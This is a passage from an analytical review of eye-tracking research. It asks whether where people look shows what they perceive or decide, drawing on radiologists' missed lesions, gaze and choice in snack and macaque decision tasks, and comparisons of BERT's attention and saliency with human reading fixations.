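In *Understanding Search and Decision Errors in Liver Metastasis Detection*, McCollough and colleagues (2026) used a cut-off of 2 seconds. They classified 75 liver metastases, cancers that had spread to the liver from elsewhere, by how long radiologists had looked at them when they missed them. A metastasis counted as prone to search errors if most of the misses involved less than 2 seconds of gaze. By this rule, 37 were prone to search errors and 38 to decision errors. The study describes a search error as one in which the eyes never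 land on the lesion, but its cut-off also includes lesions that radiologists looked at for a second or more. A missed lesion that a radiologist looked at for 800 milliseconds would count as a decision error for Kundel and colleagues, a failure of detection for Manning and colleagues, and a sign of a search error for McCollough and colleagues.

A single cut-off, however precise, may put some errors in the wrong class, because different abnormalities take different amounts of time to recognise, as noted in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, a review of how people miss targets when there are several to find. *Microsaccade Dynamics Enhance Nodule Detection and Discriminate Reader Expertise Levels* (2026) concludes that looking at an abnormality for long enough is not sufficient to detect it, and that making microsaccades (tiny eye movements during a fixation) can be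 critical, especially when the abnormality is subtle. If that is right, two looks of the same length can differ in how much the radiologist takes in.

The proportions also vary with the type of image. A chest X-ray flattens the chest into one picture, so ribs and blood vessels can overlap a nodule. Computed tomography (CT) produces a stack of thin slices, and *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports relatively few decision errors in one study of lung CT. In a virtual flight through the colon, most misses were recognition errors and almost none were search errors. The 45 per cent in Kundel and colleagues' study therefore applies to one kind of image and one cut-off, and we should not treat it as the general rate at which radiologists dismiss lesions they have seen.

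### The gorilla in the lung scan

In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe tested whether radiologists would notice something obvious they were not looking for. They asked 24 radiologists to search five lung CT scans for nodules. In the last scan, a picture of a gorilla faded in and out over five slices, near a nodule. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, the gorilla was 48 times the size of the average nodule. Twenty of the 24 did not report seeing it, although 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

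Wu and Wolfe add that the radiologists spent nearly 6 seconds on the five slices and fixated the gorilla for an average of 329 milliseconds. They regard most of the misses as recognition errors, in which the radiologists looked at the gorilla but did not notice that it was strange. The gorilla was large and dark, so it had few features of the small, white, round nodules that they were searching for.

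Radiologists have objected that gorillas don't occur in lungs, whereas they know that an unexpected tumour might. Ignoring the gorilla also did no harm to their assigned task. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of failures to notice unexpected things, found five papers on the problem in radiology, some of which used clinically important findings, such as a large breast mass. The gorilla experiment shows that radiologists can fixate on a large, easily visible object without reporting it, but it doesn't measure how often they overlook real disease in this way.

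### A missed nodule may still affect the reader

A radiologist's decision can depend on a nodule even when the radiologist does not report it. For this, the nodule only needs to make a report more likely.

Suppose a radiologist's suspicion about a spot varies normally between readings, with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 for healthy tissue and 1.5 for a particular nodule, and she reports the spot whenever her suspicion exceeds a threshold.

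| Threshold | Reports healthy tissue | Reports the nodule | Effect of the nodule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 11% | 60% | 49 points |
| 1.75 | 4% | 40% | 36 points |

With the higher threshold, she misses the nodule in 60 per cent of readings, but she is still ten times as likely to report something when a nodule is present as when there is none. Her decision therefore depends on the nodule. The gorilla may have been different, because an object that doesn't resemble a nodule may not increase a radiologist's suspicion that there is one.

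There is evidence that missed nodules affect where radiologists look. In Manning and colleagues' study, radiologists spent less than a second on each of 80 per cent of the areas they correctly passed as normal, but did so for only 35 per cent of the nodules they missed. SR Research's *Using Eye Tracking to Understand Non-Conscious Detection of Small Lung Nodules* describes a 2025 study by DiGirolamo and colleagues, which compared looking time and pupil size at missed nodules and at matching spots of normal tissue. DiGirolamo and colleagues propose that radiologists may process a nodule successfully without becoming aware of it. The study had only six radiologists and 16 nodules, and SR Research makes the eye tracker it used.

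Medical students don't seem to show this effect. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reports that students spent no more time looking at nodules they missed than at healthy tissue. Radiologists therefore probably look longer at the nodules they miss because of their training, and not just because pale spots attract anyone's eyes.

A nodule can also shift radiologists' attention when it is irrelevant to their task. In *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, radiologists briefly saw a chest X-ray with a nodule on one side before doing an unrelated detection task. The nodule drew their attention to its side, but had no such effect on people without medical training. When the X-ray was upside down, the radiologists' attention unexpectedly shifted in the opposite direction, so the mechanism is unclear.

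These results show that nodules affect radiologists' gaze and attention, but not that they affect the diagnosis. To test whether they do, researchers could digitally erase nodules that radiologists often miss and compare how often radiologists report the same spot with and without the nodule.

The threshold can also change while the evidence stays the same. Radiologists are more likely to miss an abnormality after finding another in the same image. This is traditionally called satisfaction of search, because researchers first assumed that people stop looking once they have found something. Brunyé and colleagues describe work by Berbaum and others in which finding one nodule changed radiologists' willingness to report others but did not reduce their ability to detect them. In the example above, raising the threshold from 1.25 to 1.75 would cut reports of the nodule from 60 to 40 per cent without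 changing what the radiologist saw.

Wu and Wolfe think the original explanation is wrong, but stopping early may still play a part. *Satisfaction of search* (2026) used a laboratory task designed to resemble inspecting medical images, and found that people who missed a second target tended to have stopped searching early.

### Using long looks to find mistakes

Looking time can help locate errors even when the reason for a long look is unknown. Manning and colleagues suggest telling radiologists that the longer they deliberate before calling a spot normal, the more likely they are to be wrong.

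Their figures allow a rough estimate of how useful it would be to recheck the spots that a radiologist looked at for more than a second but passed as normal. Suppose that 5 of every 100 spots passed as normal contain a nodule. If 65 per cent of the missed nodules and 20 per cent of the healthy spots get these long looks, about 15 per cent of the spots with long looks contain a nodule, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Rechecking them would be worthwhile, although most would be healthy tissue.

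Radiologists also look for a long time at spots they wrongly report as nodules. These spots had the longest looking times of all in *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of research on detecting lung cancer. A long look is therefore a better sign that a spot seemed suspicious than that it was abnormal, and models trained on radiologists' gaze learn from both real abnormalities and spots that only looked like them.

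Experiments on feedback have had mixed results. Wu and Wolfe report that in 1990 Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski improved radiologists' performance by pointing out places the radiologists had looked at for a long time but not marked. Two studies from 2017 found that simpler feedback about eye movements did not help people search. A record of where someone has looked mainly helps her find places she has not looked at, but many misses are of things she did look at. Experts also have good reason to leave parts of an image unexamined.

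*Beyond the First Read* (2025) describes CoRaX, an artificial intelligence system that combines radiologists' gaze with image analysis to predict which regions of a chest X-ray they have missed. In a retrospective test, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), radiologists accepted almost 86 per cent of its suggestions in one data set and about 78 per cent in another. CoRaX left 22 abnormalities uncorrected in the first and 31 in the second. These figures suggest the system could be useful, but they don't show how much of its success comes from the gaze data and how much from the X-ray.

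### Detecting cancer without finding it

Radiologists can also judge that an image is abnormal without having time to search it. Wu and Wolfe describe an early experiment in which Kundel and Nodine showed radiologists X-rays for 200 milliseconds, too briefly for a deliberate eye movement. The radiologists classified about 70 per cent of the X-rays correctly, and nearly all of them when given unlimited time.

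Evans, Georgian-Smith and colleagues (2013), in *The Gist of the Abnormal*, tested this with mammograms, X-rays of the breast. Their results use a measure called *d*′ ("d-prime"), which separates the ability to tell two kinds of image apart from a general tendency to answer "abnormal":

*d*′ = *z*(share of abnormal images called abnormal) − *z*(share of normal images called abnormal)

The function *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution, and a *d*′ of 0 means chance performance. According to *Finding cancer in mammograms*, radiologists reached a *d*′ of about 0.7 after 250 milliseconds and up to about 1 after 2 seconds. If half of the images are abnormal and the viewer favours neither answer, these values correspond to about 64 and 69 per cent correct. People without training performed at chance.

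After a half-second view, the radiologists also marked the abnormality's location on a blank outline of the breasts. They could tell abnormal images from normal ones, but their marks were no more accurate than chance. Wu and Wolfe report that this was true even when the radiologists were confident that the image was abnormal, so lucky fixations on the lesion are unlikely to explain how they told the images apart.

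In a later experiment by Evans and colleagues, radiologists saw only the opposite, lesion-free breast of women who had cancer in one breast, and still performed above chance. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) tested 23 radiologists on earlier mammograms from women who later developed cancer. Other readers had reported these mammograms as normal. Wu and Wolfe report that performance on them was also above chance, even when they contained no visible lesion. The judgment can't depend on a lesion in these cases, and probably depends on the texture of the tissue across the whole breast. If so, no single fixation would show what the judgment depended on, and a map of all the fixations would highlight particular places even though the relevant information was spread throughout the image.

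This signal is real but weak. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same images on two occasions, seeing each for half a second. Only 13 agreed with their own earlier ratings well enough to meet the study's minimum standard, and different radiologists agreed poorly with one another. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk* found the signal again, with no dramatic difference between half-second and unlimited viewing. Radiologists may therefore also have access to it in ordinary work, but it is unclear how much their diagnoses depend on it.

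Radiologists usually have to look close to a small, local abnormality to detect it, but they can look there and still not report it. In a lung CT study reported by Diagnostic Imaging, radiologists searched an average of only 27 per cent of the lung tissue, but 990 of their 992 correct detections were within 50 pixels of a point they had looked at. The share of nodules they reported within the area they had searched ranged from 47 to 83 per cent.

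## Choosing between two snacks: whether gaze leads the choice or follows it

Researchers can check a radiologist's gaze against the known position of a nodule, but they have nothing comparable to check a preference against. When people choose between two snacks, they tend to look longer at the one they pick. Looking at it may have made them want it more, or they may have looked at it because they had already settled on it. If the second explanation is right, their eye movements partly show the result of the decision instead of the information that went into it.

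### The food-choice task

In *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010) asked 39 students to go without food for three hours and then rate 70 snacks from −10 to 10 by how much they would like to eat them. Each student then made 100 choices between two snacks shown side by side, both of which they had rated zero or higher. They took as long as they liked, pressed a key to answer, and later ate the snack they had chosen in one randomly selected trial.

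The students picked the higher-rated snack 78 per cent of the time. For any given difference in ratings, they were more likely to choose the snack they had looked at longer, and also the one they looked at last. Students who tended to look left first also tended to choose the snack on the left.

The early fixations don't fit well with the explanation that people look at what they like. The first fixation went to the left snack in 74 per cent of trials and was no more likely to land on the better snack than the worse one. Later fixations, apart from the last, were not detectably longer on snacks with higher ratings. Differences in looking time therefore seemed to arise partly by chance and then to influence the choice.

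Shimojo and colleagues had found a related pattern in 2003, when they asked people which of two faces was more attractive. As the decision approached, people became steadily more likely to be looking at the face they would choose. The researchers called this the gaze cascade effect and explained it as a feedback loop, in which people look more at what they like and like it more because they look at it. But *Gaze Bias in Preference Judgments by Younger and Older Adults* reports that some later studies found similar patterns when people were not judging preference, which this feedback loop can't explain.

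### The attentional drift-diffusion model

Krajbich and colleagues explained their results with the attentional drift-diffusion model. In drift-diffusion models, a person collects noisy evidence for two options until the balance reaches a boundary. Here the balance, *x*, starts at 0. The person chooses the left snack if it reaches 1 and the right snack if it reaches −1. Every millisecond, it changes according to where she is looking:

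Looking left: new *x* = old *x* + *d*(*L* − θ*R*) + noise

Looking right: new *x* = old *x* + *d*(θ*L* − *R*) + noise

*L* and *R* are her ratings of the left and right snacks, and *d* sets the speed of the decision. The parameter θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the snack she is not looking at. The best fit to the students' choices and response times had *d* = 0.0002, θ = 0.3 and a noise standard deviation of 0.02.

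Suppose she rates both snacks 7 and looks at the left one. In one millisecond, the balance moves towards the left snack by 0.0002 × (7 − 0.3 × 7), or 0.00098, plus noise. The noise is far larger in any one millisecond, but it goes in both directions and partly cancels out, while the push from looking adds up. After half a second, the push totals 0.49, about halfway to the boundary, compared with a standard deviation of 0.45 for the accumulated noise. If θ were 1, the two ratings would cancel and only noise would move the balance.

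| Left rating | Right rating | Average change after 0.5 s looking left | Average change after 0.5 s looking right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | +0.49 | −0.49 |
| 2 | 2 | +0.14 | −0.14 |
| 5 | 8 | +0.26 | −0.65 |

In the last row, looking at the left snack moves the decision towards it even though she rates it three points lower.

If this model is right, looking time does indicate how much the decision depends on each snack's rating. Suppose she spends 60 per cent of her time looking at the left snack and 40 per cent at the right. Averaged over the decision, the left rating has a weight of 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.72, and the right rating 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.58. She looked at the left snack 50 per cent longer, but its rating counted for only about a quarter more. So even in this model, where gaze shapes the choice, shares of looking time exaggerate the difference in how much each item matters.

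A θ of 0.3 fitted the data better than a θ of 1, at which gaze has no influence, or a θ of 0, at which people ignore the snack they are not looking at. Krajbich and colleagues also tested a model with the causation reversed, in which gaze did not influence the choice but fixations lasted longer when the balance of evidence favoured the snack in view. This model reproduced the link between looking time and choice, but only by generating too many fixations. They described the comparison as exploratory and acknowledged that their evidence could not alone establish that fixations cause choices.

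### Controlling how long people look

In a stronger test, the experimenter controls how long the viewer looks at each snack. For example, a computer can show two snacks in turn, one for 300 milliseconds at a time and the other for 900, before asking for a choice. According to *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* (Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths, 2021), people are more likely to choose an item they look at longer, but less likely to choose it if the items are unpleasant. The attentional model predicts this reversal, whereas a general tendency to like whatever we look at would not produce it. In the model, if both snacks are rated −7, looking left for half a second moves the balance 0.49 towards the right.

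*Eye Movements in Risky Choice* reports that Shimojo and colleagues shifted people's preferences towards one of two faces by about 10 per cent by making them turn their eyes to it more often. Seeing one face for longer without moving the eyes had no such effect, so eye movement may matter as well as the time spent looking.

*Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* (Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen, 2026) reports a meta-analysis of consumer choices by Bhatnagar and Orquin, which found that manipulating attention typically moves the probability of choosing an item by about 2 to 4 per cent from a starting point of 50. Such a small effect is hard to reconcile with a θ of 0.3, which discounts the value of the unattended snack by 70 per cent. Looking can change what people choose, but a model fitted to free viewing appears to overestimate how much.

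### Prompts timed by gaze

Another technique lets people look where they want while a computer tracks their eyes. The computer asks for a decision at a moment that depends on how long they have looked at each option. In 2015, Pärnamets and colleagues reported that this could bias moral decisions, but in 2018 Newell and Le Pelley reported that it could bias perceptual judgments but not complex moral ones.

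*Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface* illustrates the idea with a woman who has given up veal on moral grounds but still finds it tempting. Her eyes move back and forth between veal and chicken on the menu. If the waiter asks for her order just after her eyes settle on the veal, she may order it, though she might have ordered the chicken a second or two later.

Even a clear result from this kind of experiment would not show that looking at the veal made the diner want it. Suppose she prefers each of the two dishes half the time, and 60 per cent of the time she is looking at the one she currently prefers. A waiter who always arrives while she is looking at the veal will find her preferring it 60 per cent of the time, even if looking has no effect on her preference. The timing of his question would change what she orders, but her gaze would only reflect the preference she already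 had.

The same source raises a concern about an experiment of this kind, which excluded 16 per cent of trials because people never looked at both options long enough to trigger the prompt. In many of those trials, people looked only at the option they preferred. They had probably made up their minds, so excluding those trials may make choices seem easier to sway than they are.

### Two predictions that failed

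In a 2026 paper, Zylberberg and colleagues tested the attentional model against data from six food-choice studies, including the original one. Ian Krajbich, who helped create the model, co-wrote the paper. The team derived two predictions from the model and checked them with simulations before analyzing the data.

The first concerns the last fixation. Half a second of looking moves the balance by 0.49 when both snacks are rated 7, but only 0.14 when both are rated 2. The snack people looked at last should therefore predict their choice better when they like both snacks. Zylberberg and colleagues could test this in four data sets. In each, as the combined rating rose, the link between the last fixation and the choice either weakened or did not change detectably.

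The second prediction is that the chosen snack should have a larger lead in looking time when people choose the one they rated lower. When someone picks a snack she rated 5 over one she rated 8, her ratings strongly favoured the other snack, so according to the model she probably spent much of the time looking at the one she chose. Someone who picks the higher-rated snack could have done so without looking at it more, so her choice is weaker evidence of where she looked.

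Zylberberg and colleagues looked for this difference in all six studies. One study had two versions of the task, so there were seven comparisons, and none was significant (*p* > 0.13 in each). A small sample could explain one such result, but it is less likely to explain all seven.

Imperfect ratings are one possible reason for the model's mismatch with the data. Someone who chooses a snack they rated lower may prefer it by then, and mislabelling such choices would blur the predicted difference. Zylberberg and colleagues added random errors to the snacks' values in one version of the model, but it fit the data no better than a version with random variation in the speed and direction of the decision. They accept that noise in the ratings themselves could explain some of the mismatch and leave this for future work.

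The problem also affects models that explain why people look where they do. Callaway and colleagues assume that people sample information from the items most likely to change their choice, allowing for the effort of looking. *Optimal policy for attention-modulated decisions explains human fixation behavior* (Jang, Sharma and Drugowitsch, 2021) assumes that attention makes information about an item more reliable and that people switch attention when the benefit justifies the effort. Both models reproduce many features of human gaze. But in both, the link between the last fixation and the choice varies with the combined rating, and neither matches the pattern of looking times in the second test.

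### A model in which the eyes follow the decision

Zylberberg and colleagues proposed a rival model, the post-decision gaze model, in which looking has no influence on the choice. The balance of evidence moves at a rate that depends only on the difference between the two ratings. When it reaches a boundary, the person has decided but has not yet pressed the key. Her eyes then turn to the chosen snack and stay there. They tend to reach it before she presses the key, because eyes usually move faster than hands.

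If her eyes take 350 milliseconds after the decision to reach the chosen snack (the average in the model) and her finger takes 600 to press the key, she will spend the last 250 milliseconds before the press looking at that snack. If she divided her time equally between the two snacks until then, she will have looked at the chosen one for 250 milliseconds longer, and none of that extra time contributed to the choice.

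The model also accounts for the gaze cascade. In each trial, the eyes jump to the chosen snack, but the time between this jump and the key press varies, so averaging over many trials turns the sudden jumps into a gradual rise. The model predicted this rise even though Zylberberg and colleagues fitted it only to choices and response times, not to gaze data.

The explanation that gaze follows the choice also passes both tests that the attentional model failed. People shift their gaze to the snack they have chosen regardless of how attractive the pair is or whether the choice matches their ratings.

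Two further observations support the idea that the eyes follow the decision. People became even more likely to look at the chosen snack in the 200 milliseconds after pressing the key, when looking could no longer affect the answer. And when the task is to reject the worse of two items, people look more at the one they reject. Other researchers explain this by proposing that attention amplifies whatever evidence suits the goal, but the same result would occur if people's eyes turned to the item they had selected for rejection.

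Turning to a chosen item makes sense outside the laboratory, because people usually need to see a snack in order to pick it up.

### What the post-decision model leaves unexplained

The post-decision model underestimates how well looking time predicts choice. In the original data, people were more likely to choose a snack if their first look at it was longer, even when they looked at the other snack afterwards. This association was significant in trials with two or three looks (*p* = 0.013 and 0.026), but not in those with four or five. The model predicts no such association in trials with more than one look. Either early looking influences the choice, or people already look longer at the snack they are leaning towards.

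*Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* provides some evidence that looking influences choice. People were more likely to choose options they looked at more, and gaze strengthened signals of accumulated value in one region of the frontal cortex and partly in another. A gaze shift only after the decision would not obviously explain the stronger signals, although a stronger signal could also attract the eyes.

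The delays in the post-decision model are another weakness. Zylberberg and colleagues chose the 350-millisecond delay to reproduce the size of the observed effects, rather than measuring it. In monkeys trained to report simple perceptual decisions with their eyes, the eye movement comes only about 100 milliseconds after the brain signal that marks the decision. The model's main predictions held for a range of other delays, but how much looking happens after a decision remains uncertain.

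The model also doesn't explain very naturally why people choose faster between two attractive snacks than between two mediocre ones. It requires the assumption that evidence becomes noisier as the snacks become more attractive, so the balance reaches a boundary sooner. But choices between attractive options also tend to be more accurate, which counts against extra noise. In the attentional model, faster choices follow directly, because looking at a snack shifts the balance toward it more when the snack is attractive.

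Zylberberg and colleagues tested a compromise model in which gaze influences the choice at first and then follows it. This model did better on the last fixation, but still wrongly predicted a larger lead in looking time when people chose the snack they had rated lower. It also underestimated the effect of the first look. They conclude that gaze before the key press probably reflects processes both before and after the decision, although no model they tested explains all the data.

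### Monkeys that looked at one attribute and used both

A snack is a single object, so where people look can't reveal which of its qualities matter to them. In *Multiattribute Decision-making in Macaques Relies on Direct Attribute Comparisons*, Perkins, Gillis and Rich (2024) had two macaques choose between drinks, using separate bars to show how sweet each drink was and the probability of receiving it. Both attributes varied at random from trial to trial, so the researchers could measure how much the choices depended on each one without relying on gaze.

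Monkey D looked more at the sweetness bars and monkey C looked more at the probability bars, but both attributes strongly affected both animals' choices. The table shows how often each monkey would choose a drink with twice the level of one attribute as the alternative and the same level of the other, based on the weights that Perkins and colleagues estimated. The calculation assumes natural logarithms and leaves out small biases.

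| Monkey | Looked more at | Weight of sweetness | Weight of probability | Chooses the drink with double the sweetness level | Chooses the drink with double the probability level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Sweetness | 1.62 | 1.83 | 75% | 78% |
| C | Probability | 1.18 | 2.64 | 69% | 86% |

Monkey C looked more at the attribute that mattered more to its choices, but monkey D's choices depended slightly more on the bars it looked at less. The less-viewed attribute still influenced both monkeys' choices. With only two animals, the study can't show how common such mismatches are, but it shows that they can occur in well-practised decisions.

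The monkeys reported each choice by holding their gaze on a drink and releasing a touch bar. Because the final fixation was part of the answer, Perkins and colleagues removed it before analysing where the animals had looked. It was the only fixation in about 25 per cent of monkey D's trials and 41 per cent of monkey C's. Had they kept it, much of the gaze record would have been the monkeys' answers.

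*Visual fixation patterns during economic choice reflect covert valuation processes that emerge with learning* (Cavanagh, Malalasekera and colleagues, 2019) reports another experiment with two macaques in which looking and preference differed. The animals chose between a familiar picture and one they had first seen that day, each standing for a particular reward. They tended to look at the newer picture first but did not prefer to choose it. As with words that readers skip, a picture could also contribute to the decision without being fixated. When the monkeys looked at only one picture before choosing, the value of the other still affected their choice, though less than the value of the one they had looked at.

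### Why the timing of a fixation matters

If people look at a snack because they have already chosen it, that last look makes up a larger share of a short trial than of a long one. Suppose someone divides her time equally between two snacks until she decides, then looks at her choice for 300 milliseconds before pressing the key. In a 2-second trial, she looks at the chosen snack for 1,150 milliseconds, or 57.5 per cent of the time. In a 1-second trial, she looks at it for 650 milliseconds, or 65 per cent. Gaze therefore seems to matter more in the quicker decision, even though it influenced neither decision.

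Total looking time can't show whether gaze leads the choice or follows it, because it combines fixations from before and after the decision. Researchers should therefore record when each fixation occurs and check whether leaving out the last few hundred milliseconds before the response changes their results. Zylberberg and colleagues removed the last 500 milliseconds when plotting where people looked from the start of a trial. No fixed cut-off will separate the two periods exactly, because the moment of decision varies and nobody observes it directly. Earlier fixations may also reflect a preference that is already forming.

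## Giving a text classifier the words that people looked at longest

Unlike a choice between two snacks, labeling a sentence from a film review as positive, negative or neutral has a right answer, so researchers can check whether a classifier reaches it from the words that people looked at longest. Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) did this in *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* with BERT, an early transformer, but the same test would work with a newer model.

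### Twelve readers and two tasks

The eye-tracking data came from ZuCo, which Hollenstein, Rotsztejn and colleagues (2018) introduced in *ZuCo, a simultaneous EEG and eye-tracking resource for natural sentence reading*. Twelve native English speakers read single sentences at their own pace. Brandl and colleagues used 400 sentences from film reviews and 407 from Wikipedia biographies, and averaged each word's total reading time across the readers.

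In the 407 biographical sentences, people looked for a particular relation, such as an award someone had won. The sentences were grouped by relation, so readers knew which one to look for, and every screen asked whether the sentence contained it. They answered correctly 93 per cent of the time, but always answering "yes" would have scored 82 per cent, because only 72 of the sentences lacked the relation.

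Brandl and colleagues also treat the film reviews as reading to judge sentiment, but Hollenstein and colleagues classify them as normal reading. The instructions only asked participants to read, and participants had to rate the film after just 47 of the 400 sentences. They may have formed an opinion every time in case a question followed, but they made no recorded decision about most of the sentences. Only the biographies have gaze data from people who had to make a decision about every sentence.

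### How closely attention flow matches fixations

Each layer of a transformer uses its attention weights to mix the word representations from the layer below. By the last layer, each position holds a mixture of many words, so a large weight there doesn't clearly correspond to any one word in the text.

Attention flow, a method developed by Abnar and Zuidema, treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes between layers and calculates how much could flow between an output position and each input word. Suppose two separate routes lead from the output back to "bad", one through weights of 0.6 and 0.3 and the other through 0.2 and 0.5. Each route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the flow to "bad" is 0.3 + 0.2, or 0.5.

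Brandl and colleagues compared attention flow with several alternatives, including word rarity and the fixation times that E-Z Reader simulates. They also trained two small networks for these tasks alone, a convolutional network and a simple self-attention network, and calculated relevance scores that divide each network's output among the words. The table shows how well each measure correlated with people's fixation times, averaged over sentences.

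| Measure | Film reviews | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| E-Z Reader | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Word rarity | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| BERT, attention flow | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| BERT, attention flow after fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| RoBERTa, attention flow | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Self-attention network, relevance | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Convolutional network, relevance | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| BERT, average attention in the last layer | 0.11 | 0.09 |

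Word rarity matched the fixations on film reviews about as well as BERT did, although it contains no information about sentiment or the rest of the sentence. Brandl and colleagues ask how much such low-level patterns drive gaze.

Attention flow also matched fixation times much less closely within each class of words. On film reviews, the correlation was only 0.16 among nouns, 0.16 among verbs and 0.12 among proper nouns. Much of the overall agreement therefore seems to come from telling kinds of words apart, such as "documentary" from "the", rather than from picking out which nouns people looked at longest.

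Fine-tuning BERT, which means training it further on labelled examples of the task, made almost no difference to how closely its attention matched people's gaze. If both reflected what the task required, we might expect fine-tuning to improve the match. But attention flow may not be sensitive enough to detect a change. It depends on the smallest weights along each route, and Brandl and colleagues note that fine-tuning mainly alters the later layers, if it alters the attention weights at all.

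Wu, Bolliger and colleagues (2024) used a different measure on the same two sets of sentences in *An Eye Opener Regarding Task-Based Text Gradient Saliency*. Gradient saliency estimates how much the model's score for the correct label would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly:

Saliency of word *j* = |∂*f* / ∂*x*ⱼ|

Here *f* is the score for the correct label and *x*ⱼ is the list of numbers for word *j*. Unlike attention flow, this measure depends directly on the label. On each task, fine-tuning raised the correlation with fixation times for six of the seven models. The average increase across all seven was 0.03 for film reviews and 0.05 for relations. Wu and colleagues conclude that models match readers better when both do the same task. But the gains are small, and the film reviews offer little support for this conclusion because people mostly read them without having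 to rate anything.

### The same sentences with and without a task

The same 12 people read 48 biographical sentences twice, first in a session of ordinary reading and later in the relation task. Their fixation times in the two sessions correlated at 0.72. BERT's attention flow correlated with fixation times at 0.69 for ordinary reading and 0.62 for the relation task, while the correlations for E-Z Reader were 0.57 and 0.53. Fixation times from ordinary reading therefore predicted where people looked when searching for a relation better than either model did.

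It is hard to tell from this how much the task changed fixation times, because they would not match perfectly even if people read a sentence twice for the same purpose. If the correlation between two such readings were about 0.75, the task would have had very little effect, but if it were 0.95, the effect would have been considerable. ZuCo has no such repeated readings to compare with. Everyone also did the ordinary reading first, so they had already seen these 48 sentences when they searched them.

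Other comparisons do show an effect of the task. All 12 readers spent less time per sentence when looking for a relation than when reading similar sentences normally. *The ZuCo benchmark on cross-subject reading task classification* also reports that the demands of a task change eye-movement patterns. Similarly, in the newspaper experiments, knowing the question changed how people read almost from the first line. Gaze can show that a reader has a task even when it mostly follows ordinary reading habits.

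### Feeding words to BERT in order of looking time

For the input-reduction test, Brandl and colleagues ranked the words in each sentence by a measure such as human fixation time. They gave a fine-tuned BERT the top word and recorded the probability it assigned to the correct label. They then added words one at a time in ranked order, recording the probability after each. A good ranking raises the probability early, which increases the area under the probability curve (roughly the average probability over all the steps).

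The table ranks the words in the review "I would not recommend Fitzgerald's documentary" twice, first by the gaze durations predicted earlier and then by the effect of deleting each word. The probabilities of "negative" are invented.

| Number of words | Word added by gaze | Probability | Word added by deletion effect | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fitzgerald's | 0.48 | not | 0.70 |
| 2 | documentary | 0.45 | recommend | 0.94 |
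| 3 | recommend | 0.10 | documentary | 0.94 |
| 4 | would | 0.05 | would | 0.94 |
| 5 | not | 0.95 | Fitzgerald's | 0.95 |
| 6 | I | 0.95 | I | 0.95 |
| Average | | 0.50 | | 0.90 |

When the model receives words in order of how long people looked at them, the first two give no indication of the verdict, the next two suggest the opposite verdict, and the fifth determines it.

On the real film reviews, human gaze was about as effective at choosing words for judging sentiment as E-Z Reader, a simulation that doesn't account for what readers are trying to find out. The relevance scores from the two small networks did best. The convolutional network tended to rank adjectives first, which makes sense for sentiment, while most other rankings tended to start with nouns.

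Gaze did better on relations, where it beat E-Z Reader and the attention flow of every transformer and came second only to the relevance scores of the small networks. This was the strongest result for gaze in the study. In this task people had to search every sentence, which may well have drawn their eyes to the words that revealed the relation.

Less interesting explanations are also possible. Proper nouns usually ranked first for relations, and a word such as "Nobel" can reveal an award by itself. Names also tend to be rare and unfamiliar, so people may look at them for a long time in any biography. E-Z Reader put less weight on names than the other methods did and too much on punctuation, so it may have been a weak baseline.

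Ranking the rarest words first would be a useful control, since rarity correlates well with gaze. The frequency ranking that Brandl and colleagues report instead puts the most common words first, and it did worse than a random order. That result shows that words like "the" and "of" are of little use to BERT, but not whether gaze provides any information beyond rarity. The 48 repeated sentences would allow a better control. If BERT reached the right label with fewer words when they were ranked by gaze from the relation task than by gaze from ordinary reading of the same sentences, the words' rarity or length could not explain the difference.

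### Why gaze makes a long list

People also spread their looking time over many words. Brandl and colleagues measured this with entropy:

Entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

*p* is each word's share of the total, and the sum runs over every word in the sentence. If every word had an equal share, the entropy would average 4.09 bits, equivalent to an even spread over about 17 words. Human gaze had an entropy of 3.44 bits on film reviews and 3.38 on relations, equivalent to 10 or 11 words. The relevance scores were more concentrated, equivalent to about eight words for the convolutional network and four for the self-attention network.

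This difference probably helps explain why the relevance scores did better, since they gave BERT a few informative words at the start. Brandl and colleagues conclude that people read suboptimally for the task because the habits of ordinary reading constrain them. But people were not trying to produce the shortest useful extract. They often have to look at a word to find out whether it matters, and looking at one that doesn't takes only a fraction of a second.

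### What BERT can use and what readers used

All the probabilities in the input-reduction test come from BERT. Human gaze determines only the order of the words, so a good result shows that people looked longest at words that BERT can use to predict the label. The calculation doesn't use the readers' own verdicts.

If a reader identifies "not" without fixating it, the word falls to the bottom of the ranking and her fixations score poorly on the test, even though her verdict depended on that word. Fixations could also score well when a reader's mind is wandering, if his eyes happen to linger on "not" and "recommend".

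A word ranking can also work well without faithfully explaining BERT. Selecting words by the convolutional network's relevance scores worked better for BERT than selecting them by BERT's own attention flow, even though those scores describe a different network. The attention flows of BERT, RoBERTa and T5, another transformer, worked about equally well. If attention flow captured what was particular to BERT's decisions, BERT's own should have worked better than the other two.

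Agreement with gaze would also have been a poor way to choose among these measures. The convolutional network's scores had some of the lowest correlations with fixation times, even though Brandl and colleagues had chosen the settings that maximized those correlations. Yet the same scores were among the best at helping BERT choose the right label. This result is hard to reconcile with Brandl and colleagues' description of gaze as a promising way to evaluate the faithfulness of models.

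### Showing new readers only the fixated words

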